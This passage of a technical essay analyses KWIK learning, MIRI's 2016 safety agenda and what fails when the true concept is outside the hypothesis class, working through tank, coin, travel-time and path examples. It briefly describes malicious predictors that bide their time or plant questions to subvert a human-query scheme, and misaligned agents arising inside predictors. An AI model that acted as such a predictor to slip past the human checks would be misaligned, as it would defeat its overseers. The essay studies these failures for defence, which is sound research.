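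1. It collects predictions from the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If these roughly agree, it outputs the shared prediction.
3. If they differ significantly, it asks the person, passes on the person's answer, and scores every predictor against it.

A bad predictor can still wait for a particular question before disagreeing, but it cannot make up its own questions. Taylor argues that asking a question that would have come up anyway is unlikely to do harm, provided the rest of the system is sound.

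Suppose there are 100 predictors. If each gives definite answers and one of them always matches the person, the scheme is enumeration, and the system asks at most 99 questions. If they give probabilities, the scheme resembles the newcomer's problem of choosing among weather forecasters. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula from Diuk and colleagues, (k/ε²) ln(k/δ), gives about 76,000 questions for one person to answer, before multiplying by a constant.

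The predictors may also disagree when the system can't safely stop and wait for an answer. Taylor suggests predicting which questions are likely to come up and settling disagreements ahead of time. The search for these disagreements has to be weak, because a powerful search through a huge number of possible questions would again let a malicious predictor plant one.

### The limits that the agenda listed

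Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. They wanted to extend the framework to richer classes such as neural networks, and expected that this would require different statistical assumptions. It was an open question what guarantees would then be possible.

Their other reservation is KWIK's "strong realizability assumption". For a learner that outputs probabilities, one hypothesis has to be well calibrated on every input. If none is, the learner may discard its best hypothesis, or may never have had a good one. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that flags its predictions, perhaps with ⊥, when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model. KWIK's ⊥ instead indicates that the hypotheses disagree with each other. Taylor and colleagues also mention Szita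 and Szepesvári's agnostic version, but object that it may need exponentially many labels even for linear rules.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues discuss nearly the same problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they call it "robustness to distributional change". In one of their examples, a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors moves to an office, where it uses cleaning materials that are too harsh or tries to wash a pet with soap. They want a system that usually performs well in new conditions and detects when it is performing badly. Taylor and colleagues consider the underlying technical challenge to be the same in both problems.

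*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites the journal version of the KWIK paper but does not discuss KWIK learning by name. The citation appears in a list of related work and again among methods that assume a "well-specified" model family, meaning one that contains the true distribution or concept. This is the realizability assumption. If it holds, the same model is best in training and in use, and a designer has to worry only about having too little data to find it. Amodei and colleagues warn that models are often misspecified in practice, and they list the difficulty of detecting this among the main obstacles to the approach.

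They also consider making the family so large that it must contain the truth, for instance by including every Turing machine, or every possible computer program. They object that a finite amount of data can only distinguish among programs up to some length. If the program that describes nature is longer than that, the model is still misspecified, and nature might not be describable by a program at all.

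Amodei and colleagues also describe alternatives that assume less. In a partially specified model, the designer makes assumptions about some aspects of the data and leaves the rest open. For example, a designer might assume that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an error that averages zero for every input, and assume nothing else about the error. This is enough to identify the weights, which remain the best ones if the mix of inputs changes. Another method estimates only how often a model is wrong, so it can detect a high error rate even when nobody could predict the right answers. Both methods still need assumptions, and Amodei and colleagues do not settle whether partially specified models can work in complex settings.

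### Why human concepts strain the assumption

Suppose a designer wants an assistant that asks before doing anything that might be harmful, and starts a list of candidate rules for "harm". The first rule might cover only physical injury, the second injury or financial loss, and the third anything done to people against their stated wishes. But a surgeon's incision injures a patient without harming them in the sense the designer means, and publishing a friend's diary may do harm without causing an injury or a loss, or going against any wish the friend has stated. The designer can revise the list after each counterexample, but never knows that it is complete. If the labels refute every rule on the list, the designer learns that something was missing, but the right rule may still be absent when a few survive.

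The bar owner and the agent on the three paths did not have this difficulty, because the owner was told that there was one instigator and one peacemaker, and the agent was told that costs were weighted sums. No one can give a similar description of harm, and anyone who could would have little need for a system that learns the concept from examples.

Realizability does not quite require the designer to write the rule down, since H can be a large class that nobody lists one by one. Nobody can write a rule for recognising cats, yet some setting of a big neural network's weights recognises them very well. Some network could plausibly match a person's judgments of harm closely on most inputs, but KWIK needs a hypothesis that is right, or within a small margin of right, on all of them, including the unusual cases that the learner is supposed to ask about. A class rich enough to make this likely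 is the kind for which the agenda found no efficient algorithm.

The two limits in the agenda therefore make each other worse.

The KWIK protocol also assumes a fixed target, which a human concept may not have. People may have no settled view on a case until someone asks, and their standards may shift over the years. The protocol can accommodate random variation in a person's answers, because h*(x) can be the probability that the person answers "yes" to x. But if that probability changes over time, no single function from inputs to probabilities is correct throughout.

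### One distribution over all the answers

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system could have a joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions instead of a list of hypotheses. This distribution would assign a probability to every combination of answers.

In the tank example, two kinds of picture were missing from the training set. For one picture of each kind, a joint distribution might assign a probability of one half to "the sunny tank is American and the cloudy one is Soviet" and one half to the reverse. Each label is then uncertain, but the two are linked, so learning one settles the other. This represents the ambiguity without a rule about tank type or brightness.

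The agenda says that useful guarantees may be possible if this distribution contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others. A short calculation shows why that might help. Suppose the good distribution G has a weight of w in the mixture M. For any series of answers, M then gives a probability of at least w times the one that G gives. A standard way to score predictions, log loss, charges a predictor log₂(1/p) bits when it gave a probability of p to what happened. So, over any number of questions,

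total loss of M ≤ total loss of G + log₂(1/w)

If the good distribution G has a prior weight w of 1/1,024 in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss can never exceed G's by more than 10 bits. This holds even if G is not exactly the true distribution, so the assumption is weaker than KWIK's. However, the bound does not determine when the learner should ask.

Christiano poses this problem in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* (2016), which the agenda cites for this idea. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable. Christiano assumes that the predictor's total loss will never exceed that of some good-enough predictor by more than 10 bits, and that its predictions are all acceptable on any day when its expected loss is within one bit of the good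 predictor's. He then asks how few bad days a designer can guarantee.

Asking about a random question each day gives a limit of 1,000,000 bad days. On a bad day the predictor is at least one bit worse over all 100,000 questions together, so a random question reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average, and there are 10 bits to find. If the predictor consists of explicit hypotheses, and at least a thousandth of them by weight are good enough, the designer can instead ask about the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, which guarantees at most 1,000 bad days. Christiano doubts that any method could do much better in the worst case, where each of many equally likely models makes one peculiar prediction of its own.

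A powerful predictor may be opaque, however, with no list of hypotheses to compare. If it gives a 50% chance of "yes", the person may be undecided, in which case a good predictor would also give 50% and asking would help little. Or the data may fit two patterns that give opposite answers, in which case asking would help a lot. The value of asking depends on how much worse the predictor is than a good one, and Christiano found no clear way to estimate this from the predictor's own output. He allowed that the problem might be impossible. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning with a full joint distribution would be intractable, so a practical system would also need good approximations. Even 100 yes-or-no questions have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers.

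### What became of the agenda

MIRI did not pursue the agenda for long as a main line of public work. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) scored progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and counted most work on the 2016 agenda as either "error tolerance" or "value specification". MIRI had predicted a 3 for both areas in 2016, but scored the results 1 and 2. For 2017 it predicted a 1 for each. These predictions covered only public results and partly reflected how many hours MIRI meant to spend, since it was turning to new and exploratory research that it planned to keep private until at least late 2017.

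By then Taylor and two colleagues were working on the danger that very general prediction methods might give rise to misaligned agents inside the predictor, similar to the malicious predictors in Taylor's scheme. MIRI still ran a workshop on the 2016 agenda that year, according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

A later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), studies a learner that tries to minimise the chance of an irreparable mistake and can consult a mentor, a trusted source of right answers, only a limited number of times.

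## What fails when the true concept is not in the class

The 2016 MIRI agenda warned that a KWIK learner may discard its best hypothesis, or may never have had a good one. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, argue that language models are normally misspecified. Larger models trained on more data keep improving, which indicates that whatever generates the data is more complex than the models.

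*Knows What It Knows* requires H to contain the target, but *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives a slightly weaker condition under which enumeration makes no mistakes, namely that some hypothesis in H fits every example in the run. A rule that identifies tanks by the brightness of the picture is therefore harmless as long as every Soviet tank appears in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. Enumeration can make mistakes when a picture breaks this pattern, and safety researchers wanted the learner to ask about those pictures.

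When no hypothesis fits, only some of the learner's guarantees still hold. Most of what follows can be derived without a new theorem, by running the algorithms on labels that no hypothesis in H would produce.

### The limit on don't-knows survives

Li and colleagues require the limit on ⊥s to hold even for targets outside H, and enumeration meets this requirement. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so the label it then receives eliminates at least one of them, whatever the target. The number of ⊥s therefore cannot exceed |H| − 1.

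The noise-free learner for linear functions uses only the inputs to decide whether to output ⊥, so it would output ⊥ on the same inputs even if every label were replaced with a random number. The same is true of the regression algorithm for noisy labels, whose matrix Q records only inputs, and of the coin learner, which outputs ⊥ for a fixed number of rounds however the coin lands.

None of these three learners can respond to strange labels by asking more questions. A linear KWIK learner has no way to become more careful when a familiar rule starts giving odd results, as a person would.

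### Wrong answers without limit

Suppose a picture of a tank has three binary features. The first is 1 if the picture is bright, the second is 1 if it shows foliage, and the third is 1 if the tank is Soviet. The target is the third feature, but nobody thought to include a rule about the tank itself, so H contains only "Soviet if the picture is bright" and "Soviet if there is foliage".

The first picture, (1, 1, 0), shows an American tank in a sunlit wood. Both rules give "Soviet", so the learner answers "Soviet". This answer is wrong, but the learner receives no label because it did not output ⊥.

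The second picture is (1, 0, 1), a Soviet tank in a sunny field. The brightness rule gives "Soviet" and the foliage rule gives "American", so the learner outputs ⊥. A person labels the picture "Soviet", and the learner deletes the foliage rule. With only the brightness rule left, no disagreement is possible, so the learner will never see another label. It will classify every American tank in sunshine as Soviet and every Soviet tank under cloud as American.

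There are eight possible pictures, and the single label changes the learner's behaviour on them as follows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 2 pictures | 2 pictures | 4 pictures |
| After the label | 4 pictures | 4 pictures | 0 pictures |

The label makes the learner answer more of the pictures, but the learner is still right on half of those it answers.

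Which rule survives also depends on luck. If the picture from the sunny field had shown an American tank, the learner would have eliminated the brightness rule instead. It may also delete the better rule. Suppose a run starts with the Soviet tank in the sunny field and continues with American tanks in sunny fields, all of the form (1, 0, 0). The foliage rule is wrong about only the first picture, but the learner deletes it, keeps the brightness rule, and gets every later picture wrong. A single exception to the best rule in H can therefore lead to any number of wrong answers.

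The learner has no evidence that anything is wrong, because the only label it has seen is the one it would have seen if brightness had been the target. A designer who reads the log finds one question, one answer and then confident predictions, just as in a successful run.

### When the version space is empty

Enumeration has one built-in check on realizability. Li and colleagues note that if the labels have eliminated every hypothesis, the target cannot have been in H. Under the original rules, however, the labels often cannot eliminate every hypothesis, even when the target is outside H.

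With two possible labels, a version space that starts with at least one hypothesis never becomes empty, however bad its hypotheses are. The learner outputs ⊥ only if some surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and others predict "no". The label must agree with one of these groups, and that group survives. Between one ⊥ and the next, the learner sees no labels, so it deletes nothing.

Some safety proposals are of this kind. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* describes a system that predicts people's answers to binary questions and abstains where its predictions are likely to be unreliable, so that it can collect training data there. If this system used plain enumeration, its version space could never become empty.

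This changes once a third output is possible. If the tank in the sunny field is British and the person can say so, that label contradicts both rules and leaves the learner with none.

In the hidden-point problem, which has infinitely many possible outputs, the learner assumes that each output is the straight-line distance from the input to a hidden point. Suppose the real outputs are walking distances in a town where all streets run north–south or east–west. The hidden point is at (4, 2), and the learner outputs ⊥ on the first two inputs, (0, 0) and (10, 0). The walking distances from these inputs are 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8.

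Circles with radii of 6 and 8 around these two inputs cross at (3.6, 4.8) and (3.6, −4.8), so the learner finds nothing wrong. If the next input is (5, 0), both crossings are 5 away, so the learner answers 5, but the walking distance is 3. As long as every input lies on the line through the first two, the learner will keep answering without discovering its error.

Suppose the next input is (3.6, 10), which is off that line. It is 5.2 from one crossing and 14.8 from the other, so the learner outputs ⊥ and receives the true distance, 8.4. No hidden point fits all three labels, so the version space is empty.

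Other inputs would have revealed this sooner. The walking distance to the hidden point is 2 from (5, 3) and 9 from (8, 7). These two inputs are 5 apart in a straight line, so the circle of radius 2 around the first lies entirely inside the circle of radius 9 around the second. No point is on both circles, so the learner can conclude after two ⊥s that its class is wrong.

Having many possible outputs is not enough, though. When learning linear functions from noise-free labels, the learner outputs ⊥ only on an input that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, so whatever the new label is, some set of weights fits it. With d unknown weights, the learner collects at most d labels, which are enough to determine the weights but leave none to test them. The hidden point, by contrast, has two unknown coordinates and the learner may collect three labels, so the third can contradict the first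 two.

If the version space does become empty, the learner still has to output something, but the description of enumeration does not specify what. Outputting ⊥ from then on would break the limit on ⊥s, which applies to targets outside H too. It would also make the union algorithm output ⊥ forever, because that algorithm outputs ⊥ whenever one of its learners does. A designer would therefore need some other signal for "none of my hypotheses is right", and the union algorithm could respond by removing any learner that sends it.

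### Labels after every answer

Sayedi and colleagues describe a variant of KWIK learning in which the learner receives the correct output after every answer, including its predictions, and deletes all hypotheses that were wrong.

As long as H contains the target, enumeration's predictions are all correct, so the extra labels eliminate no hypotheses. The two rules are therefore easy to treat as the same model.

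When H does not contain the target, the number of mistakes enumeration can make depends on whether it sees the true label after every answer. It predicts only when all surviving hypotheses agree, so a wrong prediction means that every one of them was wrong, and the label then eliminates them all. In the tank example, the first picture, the American tank in the sunlit wood, empties the version space. With noise-free labels after every answer, enumeration can therefore make at most one mistake before it finds out that its class is wrong. Without labels after its predictions, it can make any number of mistakes and never find out. Sayedi and colleagues assume that the target is in H, so they had no reason to discuss this difference.

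Whether it is realistic to expect a label after every answer depends on the task. The newcomer who follows the weather forecasts sees by evening whether it rained, whatever they predicted. For a concept such as harm, somebody would have to judge every answer, which the system was meant to make unnecessary. A single mistake can also be too many if the system acts on its answers and the result is irreversible.

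A compromise is to check a random sample of the learner's answers. If a person checks one answer in every hundred, chosen at random, the learner will give 100 wrong answers on average by the time a check catches one. The checks also make the number of labels grow with the length of the run, so the learner no longer has a KWIK bound.

A learner that sees every label can keep a running score for each hypothesis and rely more on those with better scores, rather than delete a hypothesis after one mistake. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension* cites a bound for such learners when they never output ⊥. If the best hypothesis in a finite class H makes l mistakes in T rounds, the learner can limit its mistakes to l plus a term that grows roughly like √(T log |H|). With the two tank rules and 10,000 pictures, the extra term is on the order of 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and smaller factors. An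 enumeration learner that sees labels only after ⊥ could get 9,999 of those pictures wrong, even if the better rule is wrong only once.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains that KWIK would be a special case of its model, with an infinite loss for a wrong answer and a finite loss for ⊥, if labels arrived in every round. The paper does not assume realizability. It measures a learner by its regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best hypothesis. If mistakes have infinite loss, this comparison becomes useless in a misspecified class, because once every hypothesis has been wrong, the best one has infinite loss too. A guarantee that compares the learner with the best hypothesis therefore needs to assign a finite loss to mistakes.

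### How small errors grow

Enumeration does not guarantee nearly right answers when the hypothesis class is only nearly right. It deletes any hypothesis that does not match a label exactly. After the first ⊥, it therefore deletes a rule that is off by a thousandth everywhere but keeps a rule that is correct on that input and very wrong elsewhere.

Linear functions are a more interesting case, because the learner does not choose from a list. Let D be the approximation error, the largest gap over all inputs between the target and the closest hypothesis in H. Suppose D is 0.1 and the closest linear function is 2x₁ + 3x₂. The learner receives labels for two inputs that are almost the same, and then has to answer for one that is very different:

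| Input | Closest linear function | Target |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| (1, 0.01) | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| (0, 1) | 3.00 | 2.90 |

The learner outputs ⊥ on the first two inputs. The third is a combination of them, since

(0, 1) = 100 × (1, 0.01) − 100 × (1, 0)

The learner applies the same combination to the labels and gets 213 − 190 = 23. The correct output is 2.9, so the answer is off by 20.1, or 201D. The learner multiplies each of the two labels by 100, so each contributes an error of 100D. The remaining D is the target's distance from the linear function at (0, 1).

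An adversary can increase the error by moving the first two inputs closer together. If the second input is (1, η), the error can reach (2/η + 1)D. With η = 0.0001 and the same D, that is about 2,000. No fixed multiple of D bounds the error, even though the inputs stay small and the class contains a function that is never off by more than 0.1.

If the class contained the target, the learner could safely extrapolate from two nearby inputs to a distant one, because an exact rule has no error for extrapolation to magnify. The noise-free algorithm relies on this to ask only d questions.

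The algorithm for noisy labels does better here. Two nearly identical inputs provide almost no information about the direction (0, 1), so Qx is about as long as x and the algorithm outputs ⊥. But it can still fail, because it treats the difference between a label and a linear function as random error that will average out over many observations. The gap between the target and the closest linear function does not average out. If the target at (1, 0) is 1.90, the average of a thousand noisy labels will be close to 1.90, not 2.00. More data increases the learner's confidence in its estimates without removing this error.

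Szita and Szepesvári call the assumption of zero approximation error a major limitation of the standard KWIK framework. Any learner that tolerates approximation error has to combine old labels into new answers less readily, so it will request labels more often.

### Actions that the agent never tries

KWIK learning was meant to stop an agent from avoiding a good path because of a wrong guess about its cost. If the true concept is not in the class, the agent can still avoid a good path because it treats a wrong prediction of the cost as known.

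On the three paths, the agent deduced that the stretch labelled [0, 1, 1] costs 2, so the bottom path costs 14, one more than the middle path. If the top path is closed and the [0, 1, 1] stretch is free for a reason outside the agent's model, the bottom path costs only 12 and is the best one available. The agent still computes 14 from the two labels. Since its learner does not output ⊥, the agent has no unknown cost to be optimistic about. It stays on the middle path forever, where all the costs it observes match its predictions.

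Underestimates are easier to discover, because an agent that underestimates a path's cost takes the path and observes the real cost. A KWIK learner that follows the original protocol would ignore even this observation, because the protocol provides labels only after ⊥, but a designer could easily let the learner use it. The agent never takes a path whose cost looks too high, so over time it may correct its underestimates but keep its overestimates.

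Suppose an assistant learns which kinds of help a person wants. If all its hypotheses wrongly predict that the person would object to a certain kind, it will neither offer that help nor ask about it.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) addresses this difficulty for agents that learn a model of their environment. It notes that existing methods needed the real system to be in the class of models in order to provide good guarantees. Its method avoids this assumption. In each round, the agent collects some data by following a good policy under its current model and some from a separate exploration distribution, then updates the model with both. The exploration distribution does not depend on how the model rates an action, so it can include actions that the model wrongly rates as poor. In the example of the three paths, it might occasionally send the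 agent along the bottom path.

The guarantee in *Agnostic System Identification* depends on some model in the class achieving low training error and on a good exploration distribution. Someone therefore has to know roughly which situations matter before the agent has learned about them. The agent also has to try actions it expects to be bad, which is acceptable on a simulated road network but much less so where some of them could cause serious harm.

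### Noisy labels

When labels are noisy, one contradictory example no longer eliminates a good hypothesis. If the class does not contain the true concept, the accumulated evidence tends to favour whichever wrong hypothesis is closest to the truth.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% and that it is 80%. It starts by giving them equal probability and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each observation. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 40% are

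(0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰) / (0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰) = 1.5⁵⁰

or about 640 million to one. The learner is now practically certain of a false hypothesis.

The same thing happens with any two candidates q₁ and q₂ for the chance of heads. If the true chance is p, the logarithm of the odds in favour of q₁ changes with each flip by an average of

p ln(q₁/q₂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂))

If this number is positive, the odds for q₁ grow exponentially in the long run. Its sign shows which hypothesis is closer to the truth in log loss, but not whether either is close enough to be useful. The probabilities of the listed hypotheses always add up to 1, so evidence against one raises the others. A learner that outputs ⊥ only while unsure which hypothesis is right will soon stop doing so.

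If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the evidence never permanently favours either one. Suppose the two candidates for the fair coin are a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. This difference follows a random walk. After 10,000 flips its average size is about 80, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 trillion to one for whichever hypothesis is ahead. But the difference will keep returning to zero and changing sign, so the learner may be almost certain of one false hypothesis and later almost certain of the other.

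The noisy union algorithm avoids such reversals only because it permanently removes one of the two learners. Suppose one learner always predicts 40% and the other 60%, the coin is fair, and the designer asks for an error of at most 0.05 with probability 95%. The algorithm outputs ⊥ on 13,102 flips and then removes the learner with the higher score. Which learner that is depends on whether heads or tails is ahead at that point. The remaining learner is off by 0.1, twice the permitted error. The algorithm would have predicted the correct probability, 50%, if it had kept both learners and answered with the midpoint of their predictions.

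The closest hypothesis may also differ from one kind of input to another. Suppose one weather forecaster is better in winter and another in summer. A newcomer who follows their hourly forecasts and wants an accuracy of 0.1 with a failure probability of 5% needs 3,276 disagreements to choose between them. A newcomer who arrives in October can collect these by March. The newcomer then drops the forecaster who did worse in winter and relies on the other all summer without checking again.

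Noise has one advantage: the learner has to collect many labels, which it can use to test the surviving hypothesis. If the chance of heads were 40%, the probability of 500 or more heads in 1,000 flips would be less than one in 700 million. A learner that computed this number would have strong evidence against its best hypothesis, even if that hypothesis fit the data far better than the others. None of the KWIK algorithms described so far includes such a test, but adding one would be straightforward. The test would cover only inputs for which the learner has labels, so a learner that requests labels only where its hypotheses disagree could not detect an error they all share.

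## Agnostic KWIK learning for real-valued predictions

Li and colleagues asked how KWIK could work without realizability. Three years later, Szita and Szepesvári proposed agnostic KWIK learning, in which even the closest hypothesis may differ from the target by some amount D. This relaxation suits numerical predictions, such as costs, travel times or probabilities, because they can be wrong by a small amount.

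Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a survey, notes that the original accuracy promise makes no sense when the target is outside H, and that a more general definition can relax it. The natural way is to let the permitted error grow with D:

|ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ rD + ε

The number r limits how much the learner can magnify the error of its hypothesis class. The learner knows D, H, ε and δ in advance, and the adversary may choose any target that stays within D of some hypothesis on every input. The other rules stay the same. When D = 0, this is ordinary KWIK learning.

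### Finite classes

Enumeration needs only two changes to tolerate an approximation error. Suppose a courier company has several formulas for travel times and knows that one of them is always within D = 2 minutes of the truth. The learner keeps a formula until it misses a label by more than 2 minutes. For each new trip, it compares the highest and lowest predictions of the remaining formulas:

- If they are at most 2D (4 minutes) apart, it answers with the midpoint.
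- If they are further apart, it outputs ⊥, observes the travel time, and deletes every formula that missed by more than D.

If the remaining formulas predict 30, 32 and 33 minutes, the learner answers 31.5. The good formula's prediction is within 1.5 minutes of this answer and within 2 minutes of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 3.5 minutes. In general, the error is at most 2D. If the formulas predict 30, 32 and 36 minutes, the learner outputs ⊥. No travel time is within 2 minutes of both 30 and 36, so the label eliminates at least one formula. The good formula is never eliminated, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, the same limit as under realizability.

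No learner can guarantee an error below 2D for every finite class. Suppose D is 2 minutes, one formula always predicts 30 minutes, the other always predicts 34, and every trip so far has taken 32. Either formula could still be within D of the true time on every route, so a trip on a new route could take anywhere from 28 to 36 minutes, and any prediction could be off by at least 4. If the learner asks and the trip again takes 32 minutes, it has learned nothing about the next route. To guarantee an error below 2D, it would have to ask about every new route.

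Noisy labels require more questions. Suppose labels lie between 0 and 1, and two hypotheses differ by more than 2D + 2ε on some input. If one of them is within D of the target, the expected label is more than ε from the midpoint of their predictions, on that hypothesis's side. The learner can therefore add up how far the labels fall to each side of the midpoint and eventually delete the hypothesis on the side with the smaller total. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) labels are enough for one pair, or 600 if ε and δ are both 0.05. With k hypotheses, testing every pair takes at most about k² ln(k/δ)/(4ε²) ⊥s, and the predictions are off by at most 2D + ε.

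This learner does better than the noisy union algorithm on the fair coin with candidates of 40% and 60%. With D = 0.1, the two predictions are 2D apart, so the learner correctly answers 50% from the first flip.

### Linear functions

For linear functions, the noise-free KWIK learner could turn an error of D into one of 201D, because it multiplied two old labels by 100. More generally, if a new input is a combination of stored inputs with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, the answer can be off by

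(1 + |c₁| + … + |cₙ|) D

A learner can limit this error by outputting ⊥ whenever the coefficients would be large. One way is to use a measure of coverage similar to the one in the regression algorithm of Walsh and colleagues. The learner keeps a d × d matrix, V, which starts as a small number λ times the identity matrix. Each time the learner outputs ⊥ on an input x, it adds xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of x. It then computes

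q(x) = xᵀV⁻¹x

for each new input. This number is small if the stored inputs cover the direction of x well. The learner outputs ⊥ if q(x) is above 1, and otherwise answers with a least-squares estimate that λ pulls slightly towards zero.

Suppose every input and the weight vector of the closest linear function have length at most 1. When q(x) is at most 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so their absolute values add up to at most √n. The answer is therefore off by at most (1 + √n)D + √λ, where the last term comes from shrinking the weights towards zero.

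The number of stored labels, n, is limited because every ⊥ more than doubles the determinant of V, which measures the volume that the stored inputs cover. Since the inputs have limited length, the determinant cannot exceed (λ + n/d)^d. The two facts are compatible only if

n ≤ d log₂(1 + n/(dλ))

With λ = 0.0001, this gives at most about 17.4 ⊥s per dimension. A learner with 200 weights would output ⊥ at most 3,481 times, and its answers would be off by at most 60D + 0.01. That number of questions is manageable, but the factor multiplying D grows roughly like √d instead of staying at 2.

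### Why greater accuracy can take exponentially many labels

Taylor and colleagues objected that agnostic KWIK learning may need exponentially many labels even for linear rules. A geometric argument shows how this happens when the learner must keep its error close to D.

In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly so. To construct them, we can draw random lists of d plus and minus ones and divide each by √d so that it has length 1. The dot product of two such lists lies between −½ and ½ if they agree in 25% to 75% of their places. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given pair falls outside this range is at most 2e^(−d/8). With e^(d/16) lists, the expected number of pairs outside this range is below one, so some choice of lists has none.

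Let these lists be the inputs, and suppose the target is 3D on one of them and 0 on the others. The linear function whose weights are 2D times the special input comes within D of this target everywhere, because it gives 2D on that input and something between −D and D on the others. Some linear function also comes within D everywhere if the special value is −3D, and a target that is 0 on every input is exactly linear.

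The adversary shows the inputs one at a time and labels each with 0 if the learner outputs ⊥. However many zeros the learner has received, the next input could still have a value of 3D or −3D. Any prediction could be off by at least 3D, so a learner that guarantees an error below 3D has to output ⊥ every time.

| Weights to estimate | ⊥s if D = 0 | ⊥s and error with the coverage rule | ⊥s needed for an error below 3D |
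|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | at most 1,740, error up to 43D + 0.01 | at least 518 |
| 200 | 200 | at most 3,481, error up to 60D + 0.01 | at least 268,337 |
| 400 | 400 | at most 6,963, error up to 85D + 0.01 | at least 72 billion |

If D were 0, labels of 0 on d linearly independent inputs would prove that the target was 0 everywhere. This inference fails for any positive D, however small, because the target can have an isolated spike that cannot be detected from the labels of other inputs.

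Requiring the adversary to fix all inputs in advance would not help, because the inputs in the spike example are already fixed and the number of ⊥s is still exponential. By contrast, Balsubramani reports that under this restriction the realizable problem with noisy labels needs only on the order of d/ε² ⊥s, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d³/ε⁴ for an adversary that adapts.

The argument also works for less accurate learners. If all dot products lie between −α and α, the spike can be (1 + 1/α)D high, and there are at least e^(α²d/4) suitable inputs. The learner must therefore accept errors of about √d times D, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the number of ⊥s polynomial in d. The coverage rule comes close to this limit.

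How much this matters depends on D. If D is 0.001, a spike of 3D is only 0.003 high, which most designers could ignore. The coverage rule's error for 200 weights would be at most 0.07, which may also be acceptable. If D is 0.1, the same rule permits an error of 6, even though the closest linear function's values all lie between −1 and 1.

### How the error affects an agent's choices

Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. This is plausible because R-max explores optimistically.

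Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. The total is then at most 1/(1 − γ). To keep the argument simple, suppose also that the agent knows where each action leads and has to learn only the rewards. Let η stand for the permitted error, rD + ε. The argument has three steps:

1. In the agent's model, the truly best plan looks at most η/(1 − γ) worse than it is. The learner's answers are at most η too low, and the agent overrates every input on which the learner outputs ⊥.
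2. The agent picks the plan that looks best, so its plan looks at least that good.
3. When the agent follows its plan, the result is at most η/(1 − γ) worse than the model predicted, unless the plan leads to an input on which the learner outputs ⊥.

As in ordinary KWIK exploration, the KWIK bound limits how often the agent can follow a plan that is likely to reach an input where the learner outputs ⊥. Any other plan it follows falls short of the best plan by at most 2η/(1 − γ), plus a small allowance for the occasional ⊥.

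With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. If a linear learner with 200 weights and a D of 0.001 has an error of up to 0.07, the agent may lose up to 14 of that 100. More experience does not reduce the part of this loss that comes from D. If the agent also has to learn where its actions lead, the loss can grow with 1/(1 − γ)², because an error about the next situation affects all later rewards.

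The theorem also assumes that an efficient learner exists. The spike example shows that none exists for linear functions with an error below 3D. This fits the slower learning that Szita and Szepesvári found on simple problems.

### Average error instead of worst-case error

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a less demanding measure of error than D. It averages the error of the agent's model over an exploration distribution, ν, a fixed mix of situations and actions that the agent can sample. The method has no ⊥, and the agent observes the result of every action it samples.

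The paper first analyses a simple version called Batch. The agent samples actions from ν, fits the best available model to the results, and plans with that model. Compared with any other policy, its plan costs at most

(planning error) + ½(c₁ + c₂) · H · e

more. Here e is the average error of the model under ν, measured as the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next situation. This difference is at most 2 for any one input. The factor H equals γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of costs per step. The factor c₁ is the largest ratio between how often the agent's own policy uses an action in some situation and how often ν samples it, and c₂ is the same ratio for the policy in the comparison.

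Suppose the model is completely wrong on one in every 10,000 samples and perfect on the rest. The worst-case error is then 2, the largest possible, so a guarantee based on D would be useless, but the average error is only 0.0002. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 90. If c₁ and c₂ are both 2, the model's error adds at most 0.036 to a total cost that can be as high as 10.

But suppose the agent's plan spends a fifth of its time on the rare input. Then c₁ is at least 2,000, the bound rises above 10, and the guarantee becomes vacuous. This could realistically happen because the model may greatly underestimate costs where it has little data, and planning then steers the agent there. The authors prove that the bound is tight. Sampling all actions in all situations equally often limits c₁, but only to the number of situation–action pairs, which may be enormous.

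The paper's main method draws half of each round's samples from ν and collects the other half by following the current plan, which removes c₁ from the guarantee. If a plan exploits an error in the model, the next samples contain the real consequences of that error. The agent can update the model with any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The paper compares this procedure with how control engineers already work: they test a controller, collect more data where it performs badly, and improve the model. It also reports tests of the method on simulated helicopter aerobatics.

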